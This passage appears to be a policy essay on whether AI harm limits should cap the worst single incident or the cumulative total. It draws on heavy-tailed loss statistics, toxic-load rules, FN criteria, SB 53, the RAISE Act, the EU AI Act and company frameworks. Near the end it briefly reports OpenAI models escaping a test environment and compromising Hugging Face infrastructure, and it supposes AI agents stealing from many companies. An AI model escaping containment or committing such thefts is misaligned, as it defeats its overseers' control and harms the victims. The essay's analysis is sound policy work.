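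When the expected total is infinite, no finite budget for it can be met. Halving the number of events leaves it infinite, and the CVaR is infinite too. A limit on the probability of a severe event can still be met. With ten events a year and an exponent of 0.7, the chance of at least one event above 1,000 in a year is 7.6%. An engineer could reduce that to 0.5% by cutting the number of events to about 0.63 a year.

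Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend models with an infinite average loss because these often fit the data better. The average of any real record is finite, but it may keep rising as the record grows, so it is a poor guide to future losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be sure any real data come from a distribution with an infinite mean.

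Below an exponent of 1, a single event can dominate even without an exceptionally bad year. As the number of events grows, the chance that the largest one makes up more than half of the total approaches

$$\frac{\sin(\pi a)}{\pi a}.$$

The largest event makes up about 37% of the total when the tail exponent is 0.7 and about 64% when it is 0.5. At exponents of 1 or more, its share shrinks towards zero as the number of events increases.

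### What a cap on severity changes

A cap on the severity of each event makes the expected total finite again. If a safeguard stops every loss at $K$, and $a$ is below 1, the average severity becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(X, K)] = \frac{K^{1-a} - a}{1-a}.$$

With ten events a year and an exponent of 0.7, the expected total is about 241 if the cap is 1,000 and about 2,080 if the cap is a million. A designer who can enforce the lower cap could therefore keep the expected total within a budget of 300, but merely assuming that losses stop at 1,000 gives no such assurance.

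Loss data sometimes suggest an upper limit on severity. Albrecher and Beirlant describe German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, measured each year as a share of the value of the country's buildings. The losses follow a power law, as in the Pareto distribution, except for roughly the 15 largest, which are smaller than the law predicts. A model with an upper limit estimates the maximum at 0.28% of building value. This estimate is based on only 34 years of data, and a new kind of flood could exceed it.

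### How heavy the tails are for cyberattacks and epidemics

Misuse of AI could contribute to both cyberattacks and epidemics, and the published exponents for both are mostly below 1. For cyber events, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to group claims from the same incident, which gave more than 150 events with at least two victims. Insurance payments leave out losses below the deductible and above the policy limit, so they measured severity by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year.

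Their estimate corresponds to a Pareto exponent of 0.74. (They report 1.74, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.) An event with ten times as many victims is therefore about 5.5 times as rare. Chen and Wang cite studies of cyber losses that found exponents between 0.6 and 0.7.

Henderson and colleagues extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, should happen about every 206 years. Assuming that a breach the size of MOVEit costs 2 billion US dollars, they put the loss from the larger event at 200 billion and conclude that insurers could bear it. But when they repeated the estimate on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the standard deviation was 621 years, three times the average. A log-normal distribution and a power law that eventually falls off faster both fitted slightly better than the plain power law,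 but not significantly. The claims are decent evidence of a heavy tail, but they provide little evidence about events 100 times larger than any of them.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) analysed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of the deaths. They estimate a tail parameter of 1.62, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62 and an infinite mean. The standard error is 0.52, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which includes values below 1, where the mean would be finite.

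Corral (2020) reanalysed the same data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and disputes that they show an infinite mean. His power-law fit gives an exponent of 0.34, using a different method and a much lower starting point for the tail. But a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits just as well, and data simulated from it look the same as the real data. He also doubts that the list is complete, because it contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death.

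This dispute matters more for a budget on expected deaths, which is meaningless if the mean is infinite, than for the single-big-jump result, which also holds for log-normal severities. Either way, a large enough death toll over a given period would probably come mostly from one epidemic.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a larger set of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death counts for 182 of them. They measured deaths per year as a share of the world's population and found an exponent of 0.71. They treated this distribution as constant but let the number of epidemics vary over time, then calculated the chance that the worst epidemic of a year would be as intense as the 1918 influenza. They estimated that such an epidemic was a once-in-91-years event in 1918 and is now a once-in-400-years event, because new epidemics have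 become less frequent. If they became three times as frequent, the interval would fall to 127 years.

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb capped deaths at the world's population, which gives a finite mean. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) shows how much that mean depends on the shape of the tail near the cap. With an exponent of 0.62 and a population of 8 billion, the average death toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million, depending on how Corral capped the tail. The average in the historical record is 14 million. Existing data can't settle which cap is right, because the choice mainly affects the probability of epidemics larger than any on record.

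## Should one large accident count for more than many small ones?

A limit on expected deaths treats one accident that kills 100 people the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Many people think the single accident is worse. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) reports that analysts usually express this view by giving an accident with $N$ deaths a social cost based on $N^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, every death adds the same amount. If $\alpha$ is 2, an accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each.

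Raising each incident's severity to a power $\alpha$ only slightly above 1 before adding them up can reverse a comparison between two systems. If System A has 300 incidents of severity 0.5 and System B has one of severity 80, System A does more total harm, 150 against 80. The weighted totals are equal when $\alpha$ is about 1.12, and when $\alpha$ is 2 they are 75 for System A and 6,400 for System B. As $\alpha$ grows further, the largest event accounts for nearly all of a system's weighted total, and ranking systems by that total becomes the same as ranking them by their worst event.

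### When a peak does more harm than the same total spread out

One argument for limiting the worst event starts from harm that grows faster than its cause. Toxic gases provide a measured example. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes an exposure by its toxic load,

$$L = C^n\,t,$$

where $C$ is the concentration in parts per million (ppm), $t$ is the time in minutes, and $n$ depends on the substance. HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity* lists a dangerous load for each substance, at which almost everyone in the area would suffer severe distress, some people would have serious injuries, and the most susceptible might die.

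Doubling the concentration halves the time needed to reach that load if $n$ is 1. It cuts the time to a quarter if $n$ is 2, and to 1/256 if $n$ is 8. The table shows the concentration that is dangerous over five minutes and over two hours, calculated from HSE's figures.

| Substance | $n$ | Dangerous over 5 minutes (ppm) | Dangerous over 2 hours (ppm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl isocyanate | 1 | 150 | 6.25 | 24 |
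| Chlorine | 2 | 147 | 30 | 4.9 |
| Hydrogen sulphide | 4 | 795 | 359 | 2.2 |
| Carbon dioxide | 8 | 86,000 | 58,000 | 1.5 |

The harm from methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984, depends only on the total dose. With carbon dioxide, the concentration a person can tolerate falls by only a third when the exposure lasts 24 times as long, so the harm depends almost entirely on the peak concentration.

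The same formula can compare a steady exposure with a burst. An hour at 10 ppm and one minute at 600 ppm both add up to 600 ppm-minutes, so they would count equally toward a cap on the total dose. Their toxic loads are equal if $n$ is 1, but the burst has 60 times the load if $n$ is 2 and 216,000 times the load if $n$ is 4.

The values of $n$ come mostly from animal tests, and HSE usually assumes that $n$ is 1 when it has no data. This assumption can understate the danger of a short peak. Suppose a regulator uses a four-hour test to estimate the dangerous concentration for a five-minute exposure. The estimate is 48 times the four-hour concentration if $n=1$, but only about 7 times if $n=2$. If the true value of $n$ is 2, the default therefore makes the estimate almost seven times too high.

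A peak concentration can also leave a person unable to escape. Accident-modelling software from DNV, a risk-management company, lets users set the concentration at which someone would be incapacitated. Above that concentration, the estimated probability of death never falls below a minimum the user chooses, however small the toxic load.

### From one body to many people

Toxic load describes a dose that acts on one body. The deaths of different people do not combine in this way, so giving extra weight to large accidents needs a reason beyond the number of deaths. A correct estimate of expected deaths already includes the additional deaths that occur when an accident overwhelms hospitals, so they do not provide that reason. If a hospital can treat 20 burns patients at a time, 100 casualties in one day will lead to more deaths than 100 spread over a year, and those additional deaths belong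 in the estimate of the accident's severity.

One possible reason to count a large accident for more is that it can destroy the capacity to recover. A household, company or country can absorb losses up to some size, but a larger loss destroys the income or institutions it would need to rebuild. This makes one loss of 100 worse than 100 losses of 1. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, makes a related point about Dutch flood defences. When people cannot buy full insurance at a fair price, bearing a risk typically costs them more than the expected loss. Large floods are hard to insure, but the official cost-benefit analyses assumed such insurance, so they probably undervalued protection.

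Economists usually reply with the Arrow-Lind theorem, by which a government can judge projects by their expected value because it can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers, so that each bears only a little of it. Jongejan notes that public projects can still cost each person a considerable amount, and that the theorem assumes a project's gains and losses are unrelated to national income. A flood that ruins much of a country's economy violates that assumption, while an explosion that kills 100 people in a country of millions probably does not. The argument from recovery is strong only when the loss is large compared with the resources of whoever has to bear it.

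Similarly, irreversibility favours a limit on the worst event only where the size of the event makes the loss permanent. People can correct a mistake that does reversible harm, so it seems reasonable to do more to avoid permanent harm, but every death is permanent, whether one person dies or a hundred. A village, however, can survive the death of one inhabitant a year for a century, but not the death of all its inhabitants in a day. A series of small accidents also gives people time to find and fix the cause.

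*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 guide to how it makes decisions, argues that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. It also lists irreversible effects on future generations among the concerns that have no agreed weight.

### How much do people dislike disasters?

Regulators often argue that if the public cares more about 100 deaths together than about 100 separate deaths, policy should reflect that. HSE applies this argument in *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for operators of hazardous sites, under which inspectors should consider the possibility of large numbers of people "being killed in one go" when they decide whether a precaution costs far too much for what it achieves.

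The evidence for a special aversion to large accidents is weaker than its influence on policy suggests. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues held focus groups with 78 people for *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (2007), a report for HSE. Participants chose between small increases in two risks of death, first without knowing the causes and then with the causes named. The difference between their answers measured how much they dreaded each cause. They clearly dreaded train accidents, fires in public places, murder and drowning. But the risk of dying in a train accident or a public fire is already very low, which made people less keen to reduce it further and roughly offset the dread. The report recommended valuing every prevented death equally across the causes it examined, at £1.38 million in 2004 prices.

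Another study in the same report asked people to set priorities as citizens rather than think about their own safety. They put preventing rail deaths well ahead of preventing the deaths of car drivers, but the questions described the drivers as responsible for their own deaths and the rail passengers as blameless. When the researchers used their statistical model to remove this difference, the value of preventing a rail death fell to 1.16 times that of preventing a death in a car, so most of the apparent concern about rail disasters was about blame. Neither study directly compared one large accident with many small ones, so size could still matter to people. A review in the report suggests that it matters more to them as citizens than as passengers.

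### If every death counts the same

The main objection to disaster aversion is that a person's death is equally bad however many others die in the same accident. If so, the harm of an accident is proportional to the number of deaths, and a regulator should minimize the expected total. Suppose a budget can prevent either ten separate deaths or an expected five deaths in a possible disaster. A regulator that chooses the second option because it considers disasters worse lets five more people die on average. The chance of dying also matters far more to a person at risk than how many others would die with them.

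Dutch policy has followed both views. Jongejan found that the criteria for industrial accidents gave extra weight to large death tolls, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences counted every death equally.

Extra weight can also imply absurd values. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, values one death at 7 million Swiss francs. With $\alpha = 2$, an accident with 100 deaths costs 70 billion francs, of which 69.3 billion comes from the extra weight. With $\alpha = 3$, an accident with 1,000 deaths costs 7,000 trillion francs, more than 70 times the world's annual output. Høj recommends working out the indirect consequences of large accidents and adding them explicitly. This counts all deaths equally and requires anyone who wants extra weight to say what it is for.

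Slovic and colleagues reject every formula based only on the number of deaths, including a simple count. They argue from empirical studies that much of an accident's effect on society comes from what it signals about future trouble. A bus crash on an icy road may kill 30 people without changing anyone's view of buses, while a leak that kills one person may reveal a fault in every plant of the same design. Under a worst-event limit measured in deaths, the bus crash would count as far more serious, although the leak may call for a much larger response.

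The signal argument explains why the public and regulators may react strongly to a large accident, but it does not justify a fixed penalty for size. A better reason to limit the worst single event is that a community may be unable to recover from a large enough loss. This suggests setting the limit near the point where recovery becomes impossible, rather than giving each additional death more weight than the last.

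### Limits on how often large accidents may happen

A regulator can try to limit the worst event by choosing the worst accident it considers credible and requiring protection against it. According to the Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, the reasoning is that protection against this accident will also be adequate for smaller ones. This makes sense for setting the distance between a chemical plant and the nearest houses. But the approach does not limit the number of small accidents, and it ignores any accident the regulator considers too improbable.

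A frequency-number (FN) criterion covers every size of accident. Let $F(N)$ be the expected number of accidents per year that kill $N$ or more people. The criterion requires

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^a} \quad \text{for every } N,$$

where $C$ is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with a slope of $-a$. For rare accidents, $F(N)$ is almost equal to the probability that the year's worst accident kills at least $N$ people. An FN line is therefore a worst-event limit with a separate permitted probability for each size. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, explains that some lines also have a cut-off, beyond which no accident is acceptable at any frequency.

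The Dutch limit on the yearly frequency of accidents at industrial installations that kill $N$ or more people is $10^{-3}/N^2$, so the limit is a hundred times lower for accidents that kill ten times as many people. A report by the Danish EPA (2009) found European practice converging on this limit. HSE instead gives a single benchmark, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Extending that point along a line with a slope of −1 on a log-log plot gives a limit of $0.01/N$.

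| Deaths | Dutch line, per year | British benchmark extended at slope −1, per year | British figure divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

The British benchmark allows a 50-death accident 500 times as often as the Dutch line does, but British plants are not necessarily 500 times as dangerous, because the two limits are used differently. HSE's figure marks the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and operators below it must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The Dutch line is a reference value, so local authorities may approve a plant that exceeds it, but they must justify every approval, including those for plants that stay within it.

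The two limits also have different origins. HSE based its benchmark on the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The benchmark reflects what one government accepted, and HSE warns that it may not suit other dangers such as dam bursts or crushes in sports stadiums.

TU Delft shows that the Dutch line matches a national limit on expected deaths plus three standard deviations. For chemical plants, that sum may be no more than 3 deaths a year. Suppose 1,000 independent plants each have a probability $p$ per year of an accident that kills $N$ people. The standard deviation of the national total is about $N\sqrt{1000p}$. When $N$ is large, the expected total is small by comparison, and the limit becomes

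$$3N\sqrt{1000p} \le 3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \le \frac{10^{-3}}{N^2}.$$

The slope of −2 comes from limiting how much deaths vary from year to year. That is a reasonable aim for an insurer, but it is less obviously relevant to people living near a plant. Jongejan also argues against a single line for all industries, because preventing large accidents costs more in some than in others.

### Can an FN line give inconsistent answers?

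Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that FN lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Their objection is about how a regulator judges two systems together. If both systems are just tolerable separately, the pair should also be just tolerable, and if both are intolerable, the pair should be too.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with two plants. On average, Plant 1 has an accident with 10 deaths once every 10 years, and Plant 2 has one with 100 deaths once every 100 years. The limit for each plant is $1/N$. A plant's score is the highest ratio of $F(N)$ to the limit, so a plant fails if its score is above 1. The limit for the pair is the sum of the two limits, $2/N$.

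| | Accidents per year with 10 or more deaths | Accidents per year with 100 or more deaths | Score | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plant 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 2 |

Each plant is exactly at its limit, but the pair scores 0.55 and appears to be well below its limit. The score depends only on the accident size at which a system comes closest to its limit. The two plants come closest at different sizes, so at each of those sizes, one plant's unused allowance offsets the other's risk.

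If both plants have accidents 50% more often, each scores 1.5 and fails, but together they score 0.825 and pass. A cap of one expected death per plant gives consistent answers. Each plant has 1.5 expected deaths and fails, and the pair has 3 against a limit of 2, so it fails too.

Høj gives an example of an unreasonable result. Under a limit of $0.01/N$, a plant with only one possible accident, exactly on the line, has 0.01 expected deaths per year. Another plant's curve touches the line at every size. Its expected deaths are the sum of $F(N)$ over all sizes, and for accidents of up to 1,000 deaths this is

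$$0.01 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1000}\right) \approx 0.075.$$

The criterion rates the two plants as equally acceptable, although one has 7.5 times as many expected deaths as the other. If accidents at the safer plant became 10% more frequent, that plant would fail the criterion and the more dangerous one would still pass.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. An analyst assigns a disutility $u(N)$ to each accident with $N$ deaths, multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. Because the result is a sum, the score for two systems together always equals the total of their separate scores. The method also allows disaster aversion, since $u(N)$ can be $N^2$ instead of $N$. Their criticism of the FN line does not show that every death must count equally.

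HSE acknowledges that FN curves have drawbacks but finds them helpful when used sensibly, given how few alternatives exist. It treats its criteria as guidelines, not rigid limits. It also objects that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any danger. When severities are heavy-tailed, expected disutility can be infinite even if expected deaths are finite, especially if $u(N)$ rises steeply. A regulator could still check the frequency of accidents above a given size.

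Deciding in advance what counts as one system avoids some of the inconsistency. An operator whose two plants both fail would want them judged together under the doubled limit. If the regulator kept the limit at $1/N$ for the pair, the original plants would score 1.1 together and fail, so the operator would want them judged separately. HSE applies its benchmark to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one site, which leaves less room for either move. Expected disutility is the better method for choosing between two designs. An FN line is more useful for identifying sites that need closer examination, because a mistaken pass or fail need not settle the decision.

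### Rules that limit both the total and the peak

Workplace rules often limit total and peak exposure separately because the two cause different kinds of harm. Teaching notes from Purdue University list three limits for chemicals: one on average exposure over an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week, one on short-term exposure, and a ceiling. The limit on average exposure protects against damage that builds up over months or years. The short-term limit and the ceiling protect against rapid effects, such as injury to the lungs.

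Chlorine shows why a limit on average exposure needs a ceiling as well, to rule out short bursts. The notes give an average limit of 0.5 ppm. Since $n$ is 2 for chlorine, a worker who breathes that concentration for all eight hours has a toxic load of 120, well below HSE's dangerous load of 108,000. A worker could also reach the same average by breathing 480 ppm for half a minute and clean air for the rest of the day, but the load would then be 115,200, which is above the dangerous level.

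HSE's 2001 guide shows when a regulator can safely be less strict about peaks. One type of British limit at the time allowed brief excursions above the stated concentration, but HSE set such a limit only if foreseeable excursions would not cause serious health effects.

Radiation limits have a similar structure, but their single-year maximum exists for a different reason. According to the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation-safety specialists, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) started from a tolerable dose of about 1,000 millisieverts over a working life. Spread over 50 years, that gives its limit of 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years. The ICRP set the single-year maximum higher, at 50 millisieverts, to allow some variation from year to year.

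The limit on the average dose mainly reduces the risk of cancer, which radiation protection specialists assume is proportional to the total dose at low levels. On that assumption, 100 millisieverts in one year carries about the same cancer risk as 20 in each of five years, so the single-year maximum adds little protection against cancer, but it does keep workers further from doses that damage tissue directly. The ICRP advises considering such damage when people receive higher doses over a short time, particularly if the dose is concentrated in certain organs or tissues.

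A separate limit for skin covers doses concentrated in a small area. ICRPaedia gives it as 500 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over one square centimetre regardless of how much skin is exposed. A speck of radioactive material on a worker's hand may add almost nothing to the whole-body dose and still burn the skin beneath it. Averaging over a larger area would include unexposed skin around the speck and understate the dose beneath it.

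## Which form of limit do AI laws and company frameworks use?

The main US laws on advanced AI define a catastrophe by the harm from a single incident, although earlier versions would have let several incidents count together. The laws use an amount of harm to decide which risks a developer has to assess, disclose or report, and some earlier versions also used it to decide which models a developer could not release. None of them caps harm in the way a workplace rule caps a worker's exposure to chlorine. Neither these laws nor the large AI companies' own frameworks cap the total harm a model may do over any period.

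### From "series of cyberattacks" to "single incident"

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

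- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Harm adds up within an incident but not across incidents, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries in one incident meet the test, while two incidents with 40 deaths each do not. Casualties and damage also count separately, so an incident with 50 deaths and $900 million of damage falls just short of both thresholds.

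Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The law does not forbid releasing a model that poses such a risk, so in practice the single-incident test mostly determines which risks the company has to write about.

An earlier draft would have counted some incidents together. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the July version, which covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set a threshold of more than 100 people. By September, lawmakers had deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" and lowered the threshold to more than 50. The committee's September analysis lists narrower definitions among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, but it does not explain this deletion. A court could still reasonably infer that separate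 acts in one long scheme no longer count together toward the threshold.

California's previous attempt was the Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It had no single-incident test. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, so related attacks clearly counted together. They also included the same amount of harm from criminal conduct by a model under limited human oversight, and the bill did not limit that conduct to one occasion. The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* summarized the money threshold as damage "from related incidents", which seems a fair reading.

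New York changed its definition in the same direction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. That version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's autonomous crimes. The definition did not mention an incident or a period of time, so it is most naturally read as a running total of the harm from each model for as long as people use it.

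The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces this with California's single-incident definition, almost word for word. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The July text of the federal *Frontier Act* (2026), a US House bill, uses the same test.

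The change in wording came with weaker duties for developers. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead rely mainly on disclosure and incident reports. The weaker duties may matter more than the narrower definition of catastrophe.

### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* quotes the full list: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough to make an incident serious, so deaths from different incidents don't need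 to be added up. The treatment of financial losses is less clear, because the definition gives no figure and the institute notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which could exclude stolen funds.

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code extends reporting to serious cybersecurity breaches and, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), to serious disruptions of critical infrastructure, even if a company only reasonably suspects that its model caused them. It requires each company to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, including a series of risk tiers, rather than setting a maximum acceptable amount of harm.

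Smaller incidents can still matter together under the Code, because companies must reassess their frameworks if "serious incidents and/or near misses" suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. The incidents can serve as evidence even though nobody adds up their harm. Related events may also count as one incident. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) cites a definition by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, under which an incident can be a "series of events". But that guidance concerns high-risk AI systems, and the definition appears only in a footnote, so it is weak evidence of how regulators would read the Code.

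| Text | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage | Can separate incidents be added together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Yes for a series of cyberattacks, probably for other crimes |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No |
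| RAISE Act as signed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Probably, since it has no incident test |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No |
| EU serious incident | One | "Serious harm to property" | Rarely necessary; a related series may count as one incident |

### A thousand losses of $2 million

Suppose that AI agents running on one model, with no human oversight, steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year. The total is $2 billion, twice SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but each theft is one five-hundredth of that threshold. If every theft counts as a separate incident, no number of thefts this size would meet the threshold.

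The same thefts would probably be a critical harm under the original RAISE Act, because one model's crimes would have caused more than $1 billion of damage. The total damage would be four times the monetary threshold in SB 1047. The thefts would count under the July draft of SB 53 if they belonged to one scheme, but under the enacted version someone would have to show that at least 501 of them were part of the same incident.

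SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both define property as tangible or intangible, so losses could include stolen money and data, but both exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares. Without that exclusion, a minor breach could count as a catastrophe just because investors sold a large company's stock the next day.

The definition covers foreseeable risks as well as harm that has already happened. A developer who expects only repeated $2 million thefts has no catastrophic risk to disclose under SB 53. But a developer who learns that agents have already robbed 1,000 companies should ask whether they could rob many more at once. That larger theft could be a catastrophic risk even if the earlier ones were not.

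### What counts as one incident

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act defines "incident", and the word can cover very different amounts of activity. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Law & AI counts each episode as one incident, even though about 700 agents took part in the second. It does not combine the two episodes, although both involved OpenAI agents within three months.

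This usage groups actions by target and campaign. A court could also group them by cause, which would matter a lot for AI because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. If one flaw in the model caused all 1,000 thefts, they would count as a single $2 billion incident instead of 1,000 incidents of $2 million each.

Reinsurers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A contract that pays for each catastrophe needs a rule for whether a week of storm damage is one event or several, so it usually includes an hours clause. Under this clause, losses count as one event only if they come from the same catastrophe and occur within a set period, commonly 72 hours for windstorms and 168 hours for many other dangers. The insurer usually chooses when the period starts, and can divide a longer catastrophe into several events if their periods do not overlap.

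Suppose a five-day storm costs an insurer $50 million on the first day, then $250 million, $200 million, $150 million and $100 million. The reinsurer pays any losses above $500 million per event.

| Longest event allowed | Largest loss in one event | Reinsurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $250 million | Nothing |
| 72 hours | $600 million | $100 million |
| 168 hours | $750 million | $250 million |

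With a 72-hour limit, the insurer starts the period on the second day to cover the three consecutive days with the highest total losses. Losses on the remaining days are too small to qualify as separate events. The damage is $750 million in every row, but the payment ranges from nothing to $250 million depending only on the clause.

An hours clause turns the choice between a worst-event limit and a cumulative limit into a matter of degree. Let $M_W$ be the largest total harm from one cause in any period of length $W$. If all the harm within the horizon has the same cause, and $M$ and $S$ are again the worst single harm and the total, then

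$$M \le M_W \le S.$$

When $W$ is very short, $M_W$ is the largest single loss, unless several losses happen at the same moment. When $W$ covers the whole horizon, $M_W$ is the total loss. A rule-writer can therefore decide how much accumulation to allow by choosing $W$.

Now suppose that the agents rob 40 companies a day for 25 days, causing losses of $80 million a day. Losses reach $240 million in any 72-hour period and $560 million in any 168-hour period, and it takes 13 days for them to exceed $1 billion. If the agents rob 200 companies a day instead, the campaign takes five days and losses reach $1.2 billion in the first 72 hours. The total loss is the same in both cases, but only the faster campaign causes more than $1 billion of losses within 72 or 168 hours.

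Insurance periods would suit AI incidents poorly, because an attacker can exploit a software flaw for months before anyone finds it. A law could instead group all harm from one flaw or one campaign within, say, 90 days. The number of days would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers would know in advance which harms count together. Under the present wording, they may find out only when a court decides. Henderson and colleagues sorted cyber-insurance claims by incident, which suggests that such grouping is feasible.

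### Company thresholds mostly describe capabilities

AI companies have to decide whether a model is safe before it has harmed anyone, so their frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. The companies give potential harm as the reason for setting a threshold, but only sometimes quantify that harm.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has worked this way since 2023. One threshold in its 2025 version is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. The original policy described catastrophic harm as large-scale devastation, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. It did not specify whether a single incident had to cause all of the harm.

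OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) uses nearly the same figures to define "severe harm", and its thresholds are again about capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented new ones. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so several incidents could arguably add up to severe harm. Their total would have to be very large, because the money figure is hundreds of times the one in SB 53.

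The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". Several of them depend on whether a model's help would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. That expected harm can come from one unlikely disaster or from many likelier, smaller harms. One level covers manipulation, meaning a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with it. This harm could easily build up across many conversations without any one of them being a disaster.

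Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to them. Meta then assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. One of the outcomes is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. This is the clearest case of cumulative harm in the four companies' frameworks, because no single victim's loss has to be large. But Meta does not say how much damage counts as widespread, and it does not limit the total.

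A capability threshold cannot replace either kind of limit on harm. A model that can plan a successful theft of $2 million might do so once or a thousand times, depending on how many people use it and how well the safeguards work. The company uses the threshold only to determine when it needs stronger safeguards. It has to decide separately whether those safeguards should prevent the worst theft or reduce the total amount stolen.

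Companies can also add up risk across models while judging each incident separately. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It also proposes that developers report at least every six months on the overall risk from their models. If ten models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.6%. A limit on the severity of each incident therefore doesn't determine how much total probability to accept, which matters for any numerical risk threshold.

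### Can a catastrophe build up from smaller harms?

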